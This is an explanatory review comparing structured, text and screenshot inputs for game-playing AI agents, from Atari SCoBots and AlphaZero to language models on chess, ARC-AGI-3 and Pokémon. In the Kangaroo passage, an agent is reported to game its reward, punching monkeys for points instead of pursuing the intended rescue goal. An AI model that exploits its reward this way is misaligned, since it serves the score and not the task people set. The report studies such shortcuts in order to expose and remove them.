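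Visual shortcuts can also cause worse mistakes. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, george_adams and Joseph (2024) studied VPT, an OpenAI agent that plays the building game Minecraft from the screen. They placed a stationary villager in brown clothes under green tree leaves, and the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk and punched it to death. An agent given a list of objects that included the label "villager" could not have made this mistake unless the list was wrong.

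### Agents that decide with named objects

Delfosse and colleagues built Atari agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which turn the screen into named concepts before choosing an action. The first stage produces a list of objects with properties such as position and size. The second uses human-written functions to compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network then learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree.

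A person can trace any decision through the decision tree's yes-or-no tests. In Skiing, for example, one tree steered right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

After 20 million frames of training, SCoBots roughly matched or beat screen-based agents on nine games, with slightly higher scores on five. SCoBots had two advantages in this comparison. In the main experiments, the object list came from OCAtari, which reads it almost perfectly from the console's memory, and the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and sometimes added extra rewards. In Skiing, SCoBots with this help reached human scores, while SCoBots without it and screen-based agents did worse than random play. When the researchers made the object detector miss 5% of objects and added random errors to the positions, agents that used a neural network on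 the same concepts did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo.

SCoBots revealed the Pong shortcut, which nobody had noticed before. In the decision tree, the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so its position is more than 99% correlated with the ball's, and it doesn't flicker on the screen as the ball does. When the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing, both the SCoBots and the screen-based agents dropped to the level of random play. Deleting the opponent from the object list and retraining produced an agent that could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

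In Kangaroo, the decision trees revealed a different problem. The player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but the agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys, which earns more points. An extra reward for getting closer to the baby solved this.

Agents that used named objects still learned these shortcuts, but the names made the shortcuts visible and easy to remove. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) also notes that reasoning about objects does not break the correlation between the paddle and the ball, and proposes a tool that extracts cause and effect from a game's internal state. The masked screens of Blüml and colleagues, which show only the objects, can also reduce an agent's reliance on the shortcut without naming the objects.

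Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this on more games by changing them in ways that should make them easier or at least no harder. People who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the changed version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the screen-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine of them and had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Most other object-based agents also failed when the game's behaviour changed, although new colours barely affected them.

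### Agents limited to the concepts people chose

An agent of this kind can use only what people thought to include. In an experiment with SCoBots, removing the relations and leaving only the objects made the decision trees worse in six of the nine games. The neural networks that received the same objects got clearly worse in only one, because a network can compute distances and speeds itself. Delfosse and colleagues say that their concepts don't cover the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

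*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a version whose object detector learned without labelled examples. Nobody has to write a detector for each game, but people still choose the relations.

In Go and chess the objection is more serious, because the strongest programs use concepts that people don't. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search of AlphaZero for chess concepts that do not appear in human games. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI agent, then asked four of the world's top grandmasters to study positions that illustrated them, to see whether people could understand and apply them. An agent restricted to the concepts in chess books could not have contained these new ones.

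### Which input is easier to study?

There is good support for leaving concepts out of the input, but it gives no reason to prefer pixels. Othello-GPT received moves, and AlphaZero and Leela Zero received the board. To study how a network learns about ladders, researchers only need to leave ladders out of its input. Giving it a picture of the board would also test whether it can find the stones, which is hardly worth studying in Go. In CoinRun, the most readable layer located objects, and structured input would have supplied those locations. The later layers, which combined the objects, remained hard to decipher.

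A board-shaped input can make research easier. In Leela Zero, the activations for a point on the board mostly stay at that point through all 40 blocks, so researchers can overlay them on the board as they would a saliency map on a screen. Jenner and colleagues also used the fact that Leela Chess Zero processes each square as a separate unit.

Named objects help users most when the rule that uses them is short enough to read. A neural network that receives an object list is almost as opaque as one that receives the screen, because people can read the list but can't follow how the network reasons from it. A decision tree over named concepts works well for a simple game, or wherever people must be able to correct the agent, but it works poorly for Go because nobody can write down the concepts a strong player needs.

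Researchers can also explain an agent's decisions in familiar terms that were not part of its input. Li and colleagues changed the squares of Othello-GPT's internal board one at a time and measured how each change affected its chosen move. For the network that learned from random games, the squares with the largest effect were exactly those that made the move legal. This kind of explanation requires the right probe, which is much easier to build for the squares of a board than for a vague concept like "fighting liberties".

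Probes and maps also leave out the tree search that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues deliberately studied only the network. The search consists of sequences of legal moves with an evaluation of each position, which a Go or chess player can read as ordinary variations. This is possible because the program starts from structured state and applies the rules, so it always has the exact position. MuZero searches through hidden states that need not correspond to any board, so a person can follow its moves but can't be sure what position the network is evaluating.

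## Do general AI models play better from text or from screenshots?

Most of the agents described so far learned a single game through long practice. A large language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini can attempt a game it has never practised, because it learned from huge amounts of text how to follow rules and reason about a situation. Many of these models also accept images, which makes them vision-language models. Nobody has to train them from scratch for each game, so the amount of practice a game requires matters much less, but they do have to read the board correctly on every turn.

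In 2025, models often misread pictures of boards, and text was usually the better input. In 2026, the strongest models finished long video games from screenshots and learned to play unfamiliar puzzle games almost perfectly from text. Smaller models still tend to do better with text, but only if it describes the game state. Text that only lists the colours on the screen can be harder to use than a picture.

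### How a position reaches the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a few letters, and turns each one into a list of numbers. FEN, a one-line code for chess positions, suits such models well because it is structured input written as text. It describes the board row by row, using capital letters for white pieces, small letters for black ones and digits for runs of empty squares. A row with a white rook, three empty squares, the king, two empty squares and another rook becomes "R3K2R". The rest of the line gives the side to move, the castling rights and a few counters, which a drawing of the board leaves out.

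An image encoder cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into numbers that the model can process alongside the text. The patches rarely line up with the board's squares. If a chessboard fills a picture 400 pixels wide, each square is 50 pixels wide, so some 16-pixel patches straddle two squares. The low-compute picture-reading layer for Go in the earlier calculation avoided this problem because its designer knew where the grid was.

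### Reading a board and playing on it

*Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (Wang, Zhuang and Wu, 2025) tested reading and playing separately on six games. In the reading test, the model received a screenshot and had to copy the board into a grid of numbers. In another test, it had to name one legal move. Each test used 2,000 positions. The games included chess and Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row on a 15 × 15 board.

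| Model | Chess squares read correctly | Legal chess moves | Gomoku points read correctly | Legal Gomoku moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.4% | 13.3% | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 31.3% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 50.9% | 1.3% | 41.3% |
| Random choice | 7.9% | 1.4% | 33.2% | 50.8% |

The best model at reading chessboards got about 29 of the 64 squares wrong, and even that score may overstate how well the models read the board. GPT-4o and two small open models all scored exactly 27.1% in chess, which suggests that they gave the same stock answer for every picture. If so, a model could score 27% without looking at the board.

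Playing well requires much higher accuracy than this. If a model read each square correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would read a whole chessboard correctly about half the time, and a Go board, with its 361 points, about once in 38 attempts.

Some errors came from writing out the answer. A Gomoku board requires 225 numbers in a 15 × 15 grid, and some models produced a 15 × 16 grid or repeated themselves endlessly. GPT-4o often replied that it couldn't read images.

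The results for legal moves show a second weakness. Any empty point is a legal move in Gomoku, so a model that reads three quarters of the points correctly should usually find one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than random choice, and it may have had trouble converting a place in the picture into a name such as "B3". In chess, GPT-4o was the worst of the three at reading the board but the best at naming legal moves, probably because many ordinary chess moves are legal in many different positions.

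The researchers also had each model play 100 full games against a search program, and a model lost a game after three illegal moves. GPT-4o got the highest chess score, which counted valid moves and captures as well as the result. Models often described the board and a plan plausibly, then chose an illegal move. These models date from 2024. Wang and colleagues did not give them the same positions as text, so the results show how badly the models read pictures but not how much text would have helped.

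### The same problem as text and as a picture

*SEAM* (2025) presents a benchmark that gives models the same problems as text and as pictures, in subjects including chess, chemistry and graph theory. Adding a picture to the text generally didn't help. In subjects where the text splits neatly into tokens, most models did better with text alone than with both.

Chess is not one of those subjects. A model may treat "PP", two white pawns on neighbouring squares, as a single token, which makes it harder to tell which piece stands where. A picture of the board avoids this problem, but in most models the picture didn't make up for it. The researchers also tried splitting FEN into one token per symbol. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.542 before the change and almost the same after it. The researchers suspect that the new format was clearer but that the model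 gained little because it had never trained on text split that way.

Models also made severe errors on the benchmark's graph theory problems, which show dots joined by lines, when the border between two image patches ran close to where lines met.

A later test found that adding a picture to the text can make a model solve far fewer puzzles. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) describes agents that solve grid puzzles one step at a time. Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of them from text, but only 2.8% when the researchers added the picture that human participants had seen. The drop was largest on the easier puzzles. The model had particular trouble matching places in the picture to the grid coordinates in the text.

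Training on the game itself seems to remove most of the difference. *StudentSim* (2026) describes small models trained to imitate chess students. One version received the position as text (FEN) and the other received a picture of the board, both with the same computed features. The text version scored 0.536 and the picture version 0.537, but training with the picture took about twice as much computation.

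*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for chess puzzles. Before any extra training, two sizes of Qwen3-VL did worse than choosing legal moves at random, both from pictures and from FEN. They could do worse than chance because they also proposed illegal moves, which counted as wrong. The researchers then trained one language model on a million puzzles as pictures and another of similar size on the same puzzles as text. The two were about equally accurate and failed in similar ways.

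The form of the answer made a bigger difference in that experiment. After training on three million puzzles, the text model solved 52.0%, while an image-generating model that drew the move on the board solved 62.5%. The drawing model did especially well where the right move depended on the exact position rather than a familiar pattern. With enough training examples, a model can therefore choose good chess moves from a picture of the board. Similarly, the gap between pixel agents and state agents shrank on many control tasks.

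Evidence from outside board games suggests that the newest models do much better with text than with images. *CREATE* (2026) tests models on word puzzles with picture clues, where the solver has to find one word that links several clues, such as "river" for bed, bank and mouth. Giving the clue words as text raised every model's score by 30 to 66 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 90%. But a picture of a bank building doesn't show which meaning of "bank" the puzzle needs, and models often took the pictures too literally. A screenshot of a chessboard doesn't have this ambiguity, so the advantage of text in chess should be smaller.

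### A grid of colours written as text

Text does not always describe the game state. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come without instructions, so players must work out the controls and how to win. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. People see it as a picture, while models receive each frame as text, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

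This text is really pixel input, because each number gives the colour of one cell and nothing in the text identifies the player, a wall or a goal. Every frame has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI counts about one token per character, so a limit of 175,000 tokens fits at most 42 frames. By comparison, a chess position in FEN takes fewer than 100 characters.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) compared several forms of input for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one of these games. People need about 10 actions to complete the level.

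| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| the grid as numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| the same frame as a picture | 12–24 |
| the picture and a description of its parts | 12 |
| the above, and the ability to run code | 6 |

This is the reverse of the usual result. A plausible explanation is that a long string of numbers puts vertically touching cells 64 numbers apart, so the model has to work out which cells are neighbours, while a picture keeps most neighbouring cells together in a patch. But Banwait ran each version only once, on a single level, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

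The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* concludes instead that reading the frames does not limit the leading models. It cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game when it played alone and 97.1% when it used a harness written by other researchers. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and manages what the model receives. The result shows that the text contains enough information to play well, but not that the model reads it easily, because a handcrafted harness can also help it interpret the frames. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without the harness.

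Results on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which also consist of coloured grids, of up to 30 × 30 cells, support the foundation's view. According to ARC Prize's published scores, the October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 94.5% of them but scored only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. It can evidently read a coloured grid, although the grids in ARC-AGI-3 are more than four times as large. Models have probably also seen many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 during training. Gemini 3 Deep Think once used the right colour names for the numbers in a puzzle without being told which number stood for which colour.

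Banwait also built software that converts each frame into a more structured description for the model. It lists the objects, tracks them from frame to frame and computes facts such as which areas connect. On 23 games that Banwait had not used while designing it, the software always described the geometry correctly, but its guesses about what the objects were for were right only 6% to 50% of the time. Unlike in Go, nobody can write down what the objects in an unfamiliar game mean until someone has played it.

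The description helped less in play than Banwait's main claim suggests. On the 25 public games, the agent's average efficiency was 59.4% without the description and 63.5% with it.

### Memory explains the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by how few actions it needs. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%.

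OpenAI found that the standard harness contributed to its own models' low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it answers, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step from short notes and an incomplete record of its past moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, in which the model continues from a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It received the frames as text throughout, so the gain did not come from changing the form of the input.

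The ARC Prize foundation now reports results for both a standard and an adapted setup. According to its testing policy, the standard setup is the same for every model and lets it carry forward notes, while the adapted setup uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. Models that can't process images are also eligible for testing.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. With the most reasoning allowed, it used fewer actions on the adapted setup than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes November results of 70.3% and 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's overall list for that month has Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but omits which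 setup each used. ARC Prize and OpenAI both attribute the gap between the setups to memory.

GPT-6 Astra's notes from these games show that it turned the colours into compact, structured records, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which give the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player faces. It then planned from these records. When it could also run code, it wrote programs for each new game to extract the objects from each frame and search for a solution, which is roughly what AlphaGo's programmers had done for Go.

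### Pokémon from memory data and from the screen

Pokémon became a popular test of general models because it takes many hours and requires a player to navigate a large map, win battles and remember what to do next. The first models to finish one of the games had help reading the screen. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* with a harness that took information such as the player's position and the map layout from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text. GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* that August, also with data from the game's memory.

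By mid-2026, the leading models could play without this help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a vision-only harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Fable 5 finished the same game with a harness that took screenshots. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat the card game *Slay the Spire* by operating a computer as a person would.

These runs are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the models, games and harnesses all differed. A model may also already know where to go from the many Pokémon guides online. If it mistakes a wall for a path, it can try again, so misreadings matter less than they would in Go. Still, a model that can't read screenshots reliably would be unlikely to finish such a long game. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one in the same month that it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, where it received every frame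 as text.

### Do the errors come from seeing or from planning?

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings from May 2026, when both models scored below 1%. Most often, a model correctly saw what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by the fourth step that one button turned a container, and by the sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern shown in the corner. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, which then ruined its second level. GPT-5.5 treated one unfamiliar game as a version of Breakout.

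Banwait describes mistakes like the last one as failures of perception. On a harder level, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of actions with only screenshots, but cleared the level in six actions after receiving a description of every object and how the game worked. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had only misperceived the scene.

That conclusion goes too far, because the description also supplied the rules, and working out the rules is most of what ARC-AGI-3 tests. The experiment shows that the model could plan once it knew how the game worked. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Banwait counts a wrong belief about what an object does as a perceptual error, although a player can only learn what an object does by trying things. The ARC Prize researchers count the same mistake as a failure to build a correct model of the game.

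In chess and Go, the rules are known, so errors in reading the board are easier to separate from errors in choosing moves. The 2024 models misread so many squares that this alone would have ruined their play, but they also chose illegal moves at points they had probably read correctly. Qwen3-VL's poor results on chess puzzles can't come only from misreading the board, since it did just as badly when given the exact position as text, in FEN.

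The choice between text and screenshots matters much less for the strongest models of late 2026 than it did in 2025. These models can finish a long game from screenshots, and they can work out the state of an unfamiliar game from a text grid of colours if the harness preserves their reasoning. FEN is still the better input for chess because it is short, includes castling rights and avoids mistakes in recognising pieces from an image. The tests that compared both inputs on the same boards used smaller models, so they don't show how much accuracy a frontier model would lose by playing chess from a picture.
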